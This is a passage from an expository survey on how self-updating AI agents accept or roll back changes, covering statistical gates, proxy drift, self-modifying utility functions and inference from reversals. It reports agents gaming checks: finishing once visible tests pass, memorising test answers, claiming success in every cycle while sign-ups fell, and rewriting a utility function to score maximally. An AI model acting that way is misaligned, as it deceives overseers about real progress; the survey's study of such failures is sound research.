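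Wang and colleagues print the formula with "more than w" instead of the standard test's "at least w", which includes the observed count. As printed, the formula would give p = 0 for any edit that broke nothing, even if it fixed only one task.

Giving breakages extra weight makes SAGE much stricter. An edit that fixes eight tasks and breaks one has p ≈ 0.02 with equal weights but p ≈ 0.14 with λ = 2, so the one broken task is enough for SAGE to reject it. An edit that fixes eight tasks and breaks none still passes with λ = 2, at p ≈ 0.04.

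*Regimes* (2026) describes a loop that needed a paired test. Its gate used held-out questions about long conversations and accepted any gain above zero, so it could promote a change that corrected seven answers and spoiled six. A paired test gives p = 0.5 for that result. In one run, the gains peaked at nine points with the third accepted change and then shrank, but the gate kept accepting changes.

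Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with a greedy gate using four language models on five benchmarks, which included maths problems, spreadsheets and simulated household tasks. The same optimizer proposed the edits in both cases, with the same budget. SAGE had a lower regression rate, the share of already solved tasks that an accepted edit breaks, in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and the same rate in the other. On LiveMath, a set of advanced maths problems, the rate for DeepSeek-V4 was 36.5% with the greedy gate and zero with SAGE.

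Part of that fall follows from SAGE's design, because it rejects edits that break too much, and a gate that accepted nothing would have no regressions. The final scores are better evidence that the gate helped. They were higher with SAGE in all 20 combinations, by 8.73 points on average, and DeepSeek-V4's LiveMath score rose from 34.15 to 48.78. Comparing the versions task by task accounted for 6.20 points of the average gain, and the significance test added the other 2.53.

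### Testing again and again on the same tasks

A self-updating agent makes many comparisons, but SAGE's p-value applies to only one. If an agent proposes 40 edits that have no net effect, a gate with a 5% threshold may accept about two of them by chance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE doesn't control the error rate over a whole run, because it uses the same validation tasks at every step.

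Standard statistical corrections can allow for the number of candidates and rounds, but they assume that nobody designed the candidates using earlier results from the same test set. Self-updating agents tend to violate this assumption. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate called REUSE that avoids the problem by limiting feedback. The agent learns only which candidate the gate accepted, if any, and sees no scores or results for individual tasks. It can still use separate development data to find better ideas.

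The agent can then learn about the test set only from the sequence of past decisions, and there are only so many sequences. If the gate has accepted p changes in the t − 1 rounds so far, with K candidates in each round, the number of possible histories is C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds. REUSE spreads an overall error allowance α across all of them. Each comparison in round t gets

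δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹].

With α = 0.05 and eight candidates per round, δ is about 0.0016 in the first round. REUSE divides this allowance between the paired test and a lower bound for the size of the gain. With an equal split, an edit that breaks nothing must fix at least 11 tasks to pass. By round 100, after five accepted changes, it must fix at least 69. A gate this strict needs a large test set, and Sun and colleagues used 2,000 or 10,000 examples.

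In an experiment comparing REUSE with other gates, a small Qwen model spent 200 rounds changing a program that classifies types of forest. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by the other gates were not real improvements when tested on a separate set of 50,000 examples, while REUSE accepted no false improvements. However, REUSE did not produce a better final program. Its performance came within 0.04 percentage points of the best of the other methods.

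Hu and Tang also failed to get better agents from stricter gates. The rules they examined include the paired test that SAGE uses when its weights are equal. None of the rules they tested over whole runs beat the greedy gate. This is hard to reconcile with SAGE's large gains, but the experiments used different models, tasks and ways of proposing edits, and SAGE can penalise breakages more heavily than an ordinary paired test does.

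A stricter gate can make the history more useful to later readers, even if the final agent is no better, because an entry marked "kept" is more likely to record a real rise in the score.

### What each gate leaves in the record

When the success-story algorithm undoes a change, it removes the entry from the stack. The stack therefore keeps only changes that appear to have worked, and an engineer needs a separate log to see what the agent tried and abandoned. The undone changes count as reversals because they had been in use. However, the algorithm undid them because of a fall in the same reward the agent was trying to increase, not because of a complaint or a separate test.

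A greedy gate can record a score and a decision for every attempt, as autoresearch does, but that is often too little to tell whether a gain was lucky. In the invented history, the 2.5-point gain from change 3 is a net gain of five tasks out of 200. The edit may have fixed five tasks and broken none (p ≈ 0.03) or fixed 15 and broken ten (p ≈ 0.21), and the scores before and after would be the same in both cases.

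SAGE's comparison supplies those missing counts, and a log could also list the tasks. If the agent should have asked before deleting a file in most of the broken tasks, engineers might question what the score was rewarding. They could notice this pattern only if the validation set contained such tasks and the verifier marked them correctly.

All of these gates test only whether the score really rose, not whether it is the right score. Change 5 in the invented history, the instruction to finish once the visible tests pass, raised the score by seven tasks. If it fixed seven tasks and broke none, then p ≈ 0.008 with equal weights, and SAGE would accept it at the usual threshold. The p-value would be the same even if the agent had stopped checking anything the visible tests don't cover.

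## Can a history judged by the objective itself show that the objective is wrong?

The uncertainty about change 5 in the invented history applies to every entry that a gate decides by its score alone. If the same score determines both what a system keeps and what it undoes, we can't tell from those decisions how far the score is from what the designers want.

### One record, two goals

Suppose two companies run the invented coding agent with the same gate and the same proposed changes. The first company builds throwaway prototypes and only needs the visible tests to pass. The second sells software to hospitals and needs that software to work in cases that no test covers. Change 5 raises the score by 3.5 points at both companies, and both gates keep it. Their histories are identical, even though the change may have helped the first company and harmed the second.

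To put this generally, call the measured objective M, and let U₁ and U₂ be two possible intended objectives. The gate works from M alone, so

P(scores and decisions | proposals, M, U₁) = P(scores and decisions | proposals, M, U₂).

By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under both goals shouldn't move a reader towards either. A longer history doesn't help, because it is still equally likely under both goals. Reversals add no evidence if the same score triggers them, as in the success-story algorithm.

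The argument takes the proposals as given, so it doesn't rule out learning from the content of the changes. Codex's log recorded ordinary gains for the edits that put memorised verse numbers in its programs, but anyone who knew that the program had to work on new recordings could see the problem by reading the code. A reader who finds a kept change that raised the score, and who knows from outside the history that it made the product worse than the designers wanted, has found a case that fits Skalse and colleagues' definition.

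Rejections can be informative in the same way. If an agent proposes ten safety checks and the gate rejects them all because each lowers the score by a fraction of a point, a reader who wants those checks has reason to doubt the score.

This kind of reading has limits. Change 6 in the invented history altered the model's weights, which nobody can read the way they read code. Change 5 is a single sentence of plain English, but its effect is still unclear without watching the agent work.

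### Why no automatic gate is always right

Even a gate that aims directly at the intended objective can't be perfect, as Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They treat agents as programs and use a very simple true score, which is 1 if the program eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. The gate takes the current program p and a candidate q, and must always reach a decision. It is "sound" if it accepts only real improvements and "complete" if it accepts all of them.

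Their Theorem 1 shows that no gate of this kind is both sound and complete. To prove it, take a current program p that outputs 0, and a candidate q that does the following:

1. It runs the gate on the pair (p, q).
2. If the gate accepts q, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, it outputs 1.

The gate is wrong whether it accepts or rejects the candidate q. If it accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no better than p. If it rejects q, then q scores 1 and the gate has rejected a real improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, guarantees that such a program exists, even though q has to refer to its own code.

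A gate that makes random choices still fails, even if it only has to be right two-thirds of the time on every pair. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to find, but q still exists. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't a computable procedure in the required sense.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so a gate may still work well on the changes it meets. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a single gate, the theorem comes close to restating Rice's theorem, a classical result on what programs can decide about other programs. It implies that a gate with exactly the right objective can still make mistakes, so a wrong decision in a rollback history doesn't prove that the objective was wrong.

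A time limit removes this difficulty. Suppose the gate runs each of a fixed number of candidates for at most T steps and counts only answers produced within that limit. A candidate that tried to run this whole procedure inside itself would exceed the limit and score 0. The gate can then identify every improvement in the time-limited score, but that score is only a measured objective.

### Three accepted changes that halve the true score

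Proposition 2 in the same paper shows how far the time-limited score can stray. Take six tasks, numbered 0 to 5. The true score is the number of tasks the agent eventually solves, and the measured score is the number it solves within T steps. Version pᵢ of the agent handles task x as follows:

- if x < i, it answers correctly at once;
- if i ≤ x < 6 − i, it waits for T + 1 steps and then answers correctly;
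- if x ≥ 6 − i, it answers wrongly.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | none | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | none | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 0, 1, 2 | none | 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast and spoils another slow answer. The gate measures only the first effect, so it accepts all three updates while the true score falls from 6 to 3. The same construction works for any number of updates k. With 2k tasks, the agent starts with a true score of 2k and a measured score of 0, and after k accepted updates both scores equal k.

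The construction is correct and assumes little beyond a limit T long enough for a program to read the task number and answer. It involves no hostile agent and no program that refers to itself. But someone has to propose these particular versions, and the proof gives no reason to expect that. The gate would also have accepted a version that answered all six tasks at once, which would score 6 on both measures. The proposition therefore shows that an unbroken run of accepted improvements can coincide with steady decline, but not how often this happens.

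Counting regressions, as SAGE does, wouldn't expose the decline. The gate already counted the slow answers as failures, so at each step it records one newly solved task and no broken ones.

The example also fits the no-information argument, because the scores and decisions are the same whether users give up after T steps or are willing to wait. If they give up, the measured score is the right one and the agent has gone from useless to solving half the tasks, but if they are willing to wait, the agent has lost half its ability.

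Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation from time to time with a longer time limit. This works if engineers also rerun earlier versions. Version p₃ has no slow answers left, so it scores 3 under any limit, and a longer test of p₃ alone would seem to confirm the gate's score. Engineers can see the loss only if they also run the longer test on an earlier version. A rollback history that keeps every version makes that test possible, although someone must first suspect that the time limit matters.

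### An agent that claimed success every time

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, compared gates that relied on different evidence. Their agent edited a website's landing page, sign-up steps and marketing text to get more people to sign up. A program calculated how many simulated visitors would do so, based on four features of the site: whether it had a clear call-to-action button, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. The program used the same simulated visitors throughout a run, so luck couldn't make a harmful change look like a gain.

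The agent couldn't reach this program, which ran on a separate network. In each cycle, the agent proposed a change and a gate accepted or rejected it. A rejection restored the last accepted version of the site. The researchers used three gates:

- the first trusted the agent's own report;
- the second used a stronger language model as a judge, which read the agent's summary, the full files, the exact edits and its own past verdicts;
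- the third accepted a change only if the simulated sign-ups rose.

The researchers told the judge to demand evidence, to reject by default and to beware of decorative edits that bloat the page. Each of the three gates had three runs of six cycles, for 54 cycles in all. The site began with an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

| Gate | Changes accepted, out of 18 | Share of accepted changes with no gain | Average final sign-ups |
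|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 18 | 56% | 76.7 |
| Stronger judge | 9 | 44% | 86.7 |
| Simulated sign-ups | 8 | 0% | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them sign-ups stayed level or fell. With the first gate, sign-ups peaked at an average of 95.0 and then fell as the gate accepted further changes. A history of that run would list six improvements in a row.

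The judge did better, but it accepted nine changes, four of which reduced sign-ups, and rejected three of the eight that would have increased them. A gate that accepted nine of these 18 changes at random would do at least as well about a third of the time, so the experiment is weak evidence that the judge could tell good changes from bad ones. Its reasons were plausible. For example, it accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits because this seemed clean and easy to use, but the larger page reduced sign-ups by 23.

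Park and Choi then gave the judge a task in which everything that counted was visible in the files. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge accepted no unproductive changes on this task, while the gate that relied on the agent's report still accepted them at a rate of 50%. This suggests that the judge failed on the first task because it couldn't see how visitors would respond, not because it read the files poorly.

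The third gate's 0% is true by definition, as Park and Choi point out. The gate accepts a change only when sign-ups rise, so it can never record an accepted change that failed to raise them. The figure would be 0% even if sign-ups were a terrible goal, which illustrates the no-information argument.

In one case, the judge may have been right to reject a change that counted as an improvement by the experiment's measure. The agent removed the step in which visitors confirm their email address, and sign-ups rose by seven. The judge rejected the change because it would add unverified accounts, and a business that wants real customers might well agree. A reader with some idea of what sign-ups are for could learn something from the content of the change that the score did not capture.

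The experiment was a small pilot with one agent model and three runs per gate. The researchers chose the simulator's weights, and different weights would change the size of the gap and possibly the ranking. They also changed their definition of a mistaken acceptance after registering it. The original definition covered only changes that had exactly no effect. Under it, the rate was zero for all three gates, because every unhelpful change that the first two accepted on the sign-up task did damage. The new definition is more sensible, but a larger study should commit to it in advance.

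A real web service that an agent had run for about six weeks prompted Park and Choi's work. The agent judged its own work by whether it had produced new analysis, and it accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated. Visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or flat. This is a single case without a control, but it shows how good a history can look when a system judges its own work.

### When an agent can change its own goal

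So far we have assumed that the objective stays the same while the agent changes. If the agent can also change the objective, later entries in the history may have been judged by a different objective from earlier ones.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when it is dangerous for an agent to modify itself. In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and is rewarded for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function, the rule by which it values outcomes, with one that always returns 1, the highest value. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future.

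A "hedonistic" chess-playing agent values each future moment by the utility function it will have then, so it adopts a function that any move satisfies and stops caring about chess. An "ignorant" agent uses its current function but doesn't foresee that rewriting itself will change how it acts, so it is indifferent to such changes and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent foresees the effects and judges them by its current function. It keeps that function because a future self satisfied with any move would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues prove that the option to self-modify does not harm a realistic agent.

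If a gate scored the hedonistic agent by whatever utility function it had at the time, the replacement would raise the recorded score to its maximum and keep it there. A rule that undid changes when the score fell would therefore never undo this one.

The realistic agent avoids that failure, and its entries remain comparable because it judges them all by its original utility function. But this consistency doesn't show that the function is right. "No harm" here means no harm as measured by that function, which Everitt and colleagues assume is what the designers want. They acknowledge that if it is wrong, the agent will resist attempts to correct it.

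The proof also requires an agent that always chooses the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relaxed this. Suppose each decision may fall short of the best by up to ε, and the agent values a reward one step later at γ times its present worth, where γ is less than 1. After t steps of possible self-modification, the agent's worst-case loss is about

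min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

The second term is the most the agent could ever gain. The loss can grow because the agent discounts distant harm, so a self-modification that will do great harm in 50 steps may look only slightly worse than the best option now and fall within the permitted error. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss starts at 0.01 and reaches the maximum of 10 after about 67 steps.

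An agent that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function does better. Its worst-case loss is about 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 in this example, and doesn't grow with time. This is reassuring only if the error is slight, and a score that leaves out a serious harm may be very wrong.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict that real agents will lose this much. But gates do make small mistakes, and the result shows that these can compound when an agent can change its own goal.

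### Evaluators that change with the agent

Some recent systems change their evaluator on purpose, because no fixed test exists for work such as writing a scientific paper. These systems are still unusual. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the papers in their survey kept the evaluator fixed and outside the update loop.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves agents and their evaluators together. In one experiment, the agents wrote papers and AI reviewers accepted or rejected them. The system divides its work into epochs and keeps the same reviewer throughout each one. Meanwhile, it develops rival reviewers and tests them on an "anchor", a fixed set of papers with known accept-or-reject decisions. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current reviewer only if it does better on the anchor.

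The system then erases every score that depended on the old reviewer, because mixing scores from two reviewers would make them meaningless. It can keep the papers and has the new reviewer score them when needed. The ranking of the agents changed after each replacement and never returned to the old order. When the researchers left the old scores in place, the ranking barely moved.

A reader of such a history has to know where the epochs begin, because the best agent's score often drops at a boundary even though the agent hasn't changed. Iacob and colleagues therefore compare scores across epochs only when they come from the anchor, which exists for the reviewers but not for the writers. As a result, the writers' scores don't show whether the best writer of one epoch is better than the best writer of the epoch before.

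Changing the evaluator can correct a fault in the objective. In a comparison system that kept its evaluators fixed during the search, a reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. The Red Queen system countered this bias by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 32% of the papers in the anchor's dataset and 29–31% of the AI-written ones. Equal rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, but no human experts assessed the AI-written papers.

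An evaluator can also change without anyone intending it. Iacob and colleagues note that a model's provider may update it during a run. Ren and colleagues warn that a judge with more computing time may examine work more thoroughly, which can look like a change in the agent.

If engineers have saved the earlier versions, they can distinguish a change in the evaluator from a change in the system. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends scoring the same version with different evaluators to detect the first, and scoring successive versions with one fixed evaluator to detect the second. Suppose a history records a rise from 60% for version 1 under the old evaluator to 70% for version 2 under the new one. Engineers rescore both versions and find that the old evaluator gives only 59% to version 2, while the new one gives 71% to version 1. Both evaluators score version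 2 one point lower than version 1, so the recorded gain came entirely from the new evaluator's more lenient scoring.

If the old judge rates version 1 higher and the new judge rates version 2 higher, rescoring can't show which judge is closer to what the designers want. The Red Queen system uses the anchor to decide, but Iacob and colleagues warn that a weak, noisy or biased anchor would let the system's evaluators drift from one epoch to the next.

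## What does a reversal made on outside evidence tell us?

The two companies that run the invented coding agent have identical histories only while the gate determines every decision. Suppose both adopt change 5, the instruction to finish once the visible tests pass. The company that builds prototypes hears no complaints. The company that supplies hospitals receives reports of failures in cases that no test covered, and it reverses the change. The histories now differ because of an outside measure, so they can tell a reader something about the goal. How much a reader can learn depends on why the score and the outside measure disagreed, and on how often they would disagree if the score were right.

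### Three explanations and a retest

When someone reverses a change that had raised the score, there are three possible explanations. The first is noise, meaning the gain was a lucky measurement, which the optimizer's curse makes likely, and would vanish on fresh data. The second is a defect in the change, such as a fault that appears when an outside service is slow, so the score is now lower than before. The third is misspecification, meaning the score really did rise but something else the designers care about got worse. A conflicting reversal is one where the gain holds up on retesting but an outside measure has worsened.

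To find out which explanation fits, engineers can restore the saved versions from just before and just after the change, and run both on fresh tasks with the original score. Take change 4 in the invented history, the memory of past fixes that put code from other projects into customers' work. A retest might give any of these results:

| Explanation | Score without change 4 | Score with change 4 | Likely reading of the complaints |
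|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 64.4% | 64.6% | The change brought no gain to set against them |
| Defect | 64.4% | 60.2% | The agent has become worse at its tasks |
| Misspecification | 64.4% | 68.7% | The score leaves out a harm |

Another 200 tasks would be too few for this, because the typical error would be about 2.2 points, as in Hu and Tang's example. With 1,000 tasks, it would be about 1.0 point. Everything other than the change must also stay the same.

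The fresh tasks should come from the same source as the gate's. Rerunning the old tasks isn't enough, because Codex's memorised verse numbers would have kept their advantage on the old recordings and lost it on new ones. More realistic tasks make it harder to identify why an update failed. In a study in *SpecBench* (2026), agents optimised code against public tests while the researchers kept a set of "real" tasks hidden. The public score rose without a gain on the real tasks in 73.8% of optimisations of graphics-chip programs and 46.8% of those on a set of algorithm problems. Some agents may have tuned their code to particular tests, and some tests may have rewarded the wrong thing, but the percentages don't separate these causes.

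Medical researchers call the conflicting pattern the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves a surrogate, such as a blood test result, and patients with better results generally do better, yet the treatment harms them. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule this out. For the agent, the conditions are that a higher score goes with more satisfied customers, that the change doesn't lower the score, and that at any given score customers are at least as satisfied with the change as without it. Change 4 would break the last condition, because copying code between projects harms customers in a way the score doesn't measure. A score can therefore track the goal well for most changes and still mislead engineers about one of them.

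### Mixed cases and other reasons for a reversal

Real reversals often have more than one explanation. A retest of change 4 might find a gain of only two points, in which case the recorded 4.5 was partly real and partly luck. The change might also involve both a defect and a misspecified objective. Its memory should have kept customers' projects apart, and engineers could probably fix that without losing the gain. But the score still wouldn't reflect a leak, so the gate could let the next one through.

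People also reverse changes for reasons that have little to do with how well the changes work. Yan, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing and identifying reverted commits*, examined 125,241 commits (recorded code changes) in ten open-source projects. Developers had reverted 3,171 of them, or 2.53%, and a tool for tracing bugs linked only 39% of the reverted commits to a defect. The tool finds faulty commits through later bug fixes, so it may miss faults that the reversal itself removed. Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues (2016), in *Why are Commits Being Reverted?*, identified 13 common reasons for reversals in six software systems, including incomplete fixes, temporary workarounds and features that proved unnecessary.

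People often don't record clearly why they reversed a change. *ReDef* (2025), which builds a collection of faulty code changes from reverted commits, started with 6,257 candidates and discarded about half, mostly because developers hadn't explained well enough why they reverted them.

A reversal made because of cost can be evidence of misspecification if the company always wanted an affordable agent and the score ignored running costs. A doubled bill is then an outside measure like any other. If the company's budget has shrunk since the gate kept the change, the company now wants something different, and the score may have been right at the time. A reversal after a critical news story may mainly reflect the company's concern for its reputation, and one after a new law may reflect only the law.

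### Corrections as evidence about the goal

Some research on robots treats the things people do to direct or stop a machine as evidence about what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply this to the reward function, the score that a designer writes for a robot. They assume that designers are imperfect but sensible, and write this as

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w\* · φ(ξ)]).

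Here w̃ is the set of weights the designer wrote down for features such as terrain types, and w\* is the set that would express what she really wants. M̃ is the environment she had in mind. ξ is the robot's route there when it follows w̃, φ(ξ) counts the features along that route, and E averages over possible routes. A larger β means a more skilful designer. She is therefore more likely to write down weights that would lead to the behaviour she wants in the environment she had in mind.

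Hadfield-Menell and Milli's group tested this in a simulated world called Lavaland. The designer writes a score for maps of dirt and grass, and the robot is then given maps that are 5% lava. A penalty for lava could not have changed the robot's behaviour on the original maps, so the written score provides no evidence about whether the designer minds lava. A robot that took this into account, and planned for the worst of the plausible objectives, avoided lava far more reliably than one that took the score literally. It did less well when a classifier first sorted the lava into one of the familiar terrains. The same caution would also make it avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

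The designers of the hypothetical coding agent may never have imagined a memory that carries code from one customer to another. If so, the fact that the score doesn't penalize it doesn't show that they would accept it.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the idea to many kinds of human behaviour, including demonstrations, spoken instructions, physical corrections and switching a robot off. They treat each of these as a choice c\* from a set of options C. In the simplest case, where each option leads to one definite behaviour, its probability is

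P(c\* | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c\*))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c))),

where the sum runs over every option c in C. The function r is a candidate for the person's true objective, and ψ translates each option into the robot behaviour that follows from it. The parameter β again measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at a very high β she almost always picks the best option.

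A person who could switch a robot off has two options. If she presses the switch, the robot stays where it is, and if she does nothing, it carries on. A rollback is similar, because an engineer can restore the old version or leave the new one running. If U(old) and U(new) are the values of the two versions under a candidate goal, the formula becomes

P(rollback | U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(old) − U(new)])).

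If β = 1, the probability of a rollback is 88% under a goal that makes the old version better by two units and 12% under a goal that makes the new version better by two units, so a rollback favours the first goal by about 7.4 to 1. If the engineer is much less reliable, with β = 0.1, the probabilities are 55% and 45%, and a rollback favours the first goal by only 1.2 to 1.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can learn that its plan was bad when a person switches it off, but not when lightning does. An automatic rollback that depends only on the gate's score is like the lightning, because it would happen whatever the designers wanted.

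### What the formula assumes about the person

The formula assumes that the person knows enough about both versions to prefer the better one more often than not. The off-switch paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't treat the toddler's use of an off switch as good evidence about its driving. Similarly, if an engineer reverses an update in the middle of the night because of a misleading dashboard, the reversal may be poor evidence about the update.

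A reader also has to know what options the person had. Suppose an engineer can only roll back a whole release, which contains one bad change and five good ones. Someone who believes she could have undone them separately will conclude that she disliked all six. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) found that mistakes about the available options vary greatly in how much harm they do. In the most extreme case, a robot takes the person's choice to be the worst one for her true objective, and so learns something close to the opposite of what she wants.

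Short-sightedness can also mislead a reader. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations of people who were irrational in ways the standard formula doesn't describe, such as looking only a few steps ahead. Assuming the formula anyway did more damage to the inference than the irrationality itself. A support team that reverses whatever caused complaints this week may be short-sighted in the same way, and its reversals would then mostly reflect immediate annoyances.

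Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small error in the model of the person can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred objective, though their examples are deliberately adversarial. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the objective is at most proportional to the error in the model, so a rough idea of how engineers decide on reversals should still be useful.

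Even if we model the engineer perfectly, a rollback compares only two versions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses people's preferences between pairs of behaviours to correct a written reward, mainly where that reward ranks a pair wrongly. Such an error can usually be corrected in more than one way, by raising the reward for the preferred behaviour or lowering it for the other. A reversal that conflicts with the score likewise suggests that the score ranks the two versions wrongly, but it doesn't show how to correct the score.

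### One conflicting reversal

Suppose a reader knows only that someone has reversed a change. Before seeing any retest, she assigns a probability of 0.5 to noise, 0.4 to a defect and 0.1 to misspecification. The retest then shows the conflicting pattern. All the numbers here are invented.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of the conflicting pattern | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
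| Noise | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 20% |
| Defect | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.040 | 32% |
| Misspecification | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 48% |

The 0.05 allows for a worthless change showing a gain by chance a second time. The 0.10 allows for a defect that appears only in live use, so that the retest still shows a gain. The figure for misspecification is below 1 because a retest can miss a real gain and an outside measure can miss a real harm. The products add up to 0.125, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Misspecification rises from 10% to 48%, making it the leading explanation but slightly less likely than not.

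The prior for noise should depend on the gate. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, about 19% of the changes kept by a gate that used only the best score brought no real gain, compared with about 2% for a gate that added a paired test. If a stricter gate halves the reader's prior for noise to 0.25 and the other two priors rise in proportion, the probability of misspecification after the same conflicting reversal is 55%.

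### Six conflicting reversals in twenty

A whole history can provide stronger evidence. Suppose that 6 of its 20 reversals are conflicting. If the objective is wrong, the reader expects 40% of reversals to be conflicting. If it is right, she still expects 10%, because outside measures are sometimes mistaken. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the history is in each case:

(0.4/0.1)⁶ × (0.6/0.9)¹⁴ ≈ 14.

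A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 14 gives odds of about 14 to 9, or a probability of 61% that the objective is wrong.

The result depends heavily on the 10%, the ordinary rate of conflicting reversals:

| Ordinary rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the objective is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 | 61% |
| 20% | 1.1 | 11% |
| 30% | 0.65 | 7% |

If the ordinary rate is 20%, the reader learns almost nothing from the six reversals, and if it is 30%, they are weak evidence that the objective is right. The reader therefore needs to know the ordinary rate before drawing a conclusion from the number of conflicting reversals.

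The ordinary rate can be high simply because engineers check many things. If they check 20 independent outside measures and each has a 5% chance of looking worse by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Outside measures can also be less sensitive than the score. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) describes this problem at Netflix, where most product changes have too small an effect on subscriber retention for an ordinary experiment to detect. Chou's method takes a weighted average of the effect on retention and the effect on a more sensitive stand-in, such as viewing, and gives retention more weight in larger experiments. By the same reasoning, a reversal based on a dozen complaints should count for less than one based on a careful comparison of 10,000 users.

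The ordinary rate is also likely to vary between teams. In Yan and colleagues' study, the share of reverted commits linked to a defect ranged from 16% in Hive, a data-warehouse project, to 55% in a set of Java programming tools. These figures are for defects rather than conflicting reversals, but they suggest that one team's ordinary rate may be a poor guide to another's.

A company can estimate its own rate from past experiments that recorded both measures. Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues (2024), in *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them*, did something similar at the video company ShareChat. They counted how often a metric moved significantly in the wrong direction in experiments where the better version was already known. Three common metrics, including the time users spent on the platform, never did. This is encouraging, but a metric that rarely moves significantly at all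 will also rarely do so in the wrong direction.

Disagreement can come from noise or from a real difference between the measures, across a whole history as well as in a single reversal. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, separate these with a formula for how well a proxy's measured effect predicts the true effect on the long-term outcome:

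quality = ρ / √(1 + V/S).

Here, ρ is the correlation between the changes' true effects on the proxy and on the outcome, V is the variance of the measurement error, and S is the variance of the true effects on the proxy. A perfectly aligned proxy (ρ = 1) with three times as much noise as signal (V = 3S) has a quality of 0.5, as does a noiseless proxy (V = 0) with ρ = 0.5. Larger experiments would improve the quality of the first proxy but not the second. The researchers applied the method to 307 experiments on a recommendation system, using the spread of results across them to estimate the true effects.

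### Changes and harms that the record leaves out

These calculations include only changes that were deployed. A bank has to make a loan to learn whether the borrower will repay it, and engineers learn how customers react to a change only if the gate accepts it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) calls this the selective labels problem, in which past decisions leave the true outcome unknown for some cases.

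In a rollback history, this hides one of the two possible kinds of disagreement. The record can show that a change raised the score and harmed customers, but not that a change that lowered the score would have helped them, because the gate rejected it. Customers might have liked Change 2 in the invented history, which made the search tool return whole files and lowered the score by 1.5 points, but they never got to use it.

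De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that standard statistical corrections often fail here. These corrections typically give extra weight to accepted cases that resemble the rejected ones, but no such cases exist if the gate rejects every change of a certain kind. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proposes using decision-makers with different rules, since one may accept a case that another would have rejected. Companies could do the same by sending similar proposals through different gates and comparing the results. Accepting or reversing some changes at random would also help.

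Even for accepted changes, some harms go unrecorded because nobody looked for them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains a similar problem in medicine, called verification bias, in which estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong because only selected patients receive the definitive examination. Engineers, too, are likely to examine a change most closely when they already suspect it. Harms that produce complaints will then lead to reversals, but a gradual loss of quality that customers don't notice may never lead to one.

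Reversals can also share a cause. The calculation for the 20 reversals multiplied their probabilities, which assumes that they are independent once we know whether the objective is right. Jeon and colleagues make the same assumption when they combine several signals from a person. But a single leak of customers' code could lead engineers to undo six changes. If those six count as one event and the other 14 are independent, the history has one conflicting reversal in 15. With an ordinary rate of 10%, the likelihood ratio falls from 14 to 0.014, and the probability of a wrong objective falls from 61% to about 0.2%.

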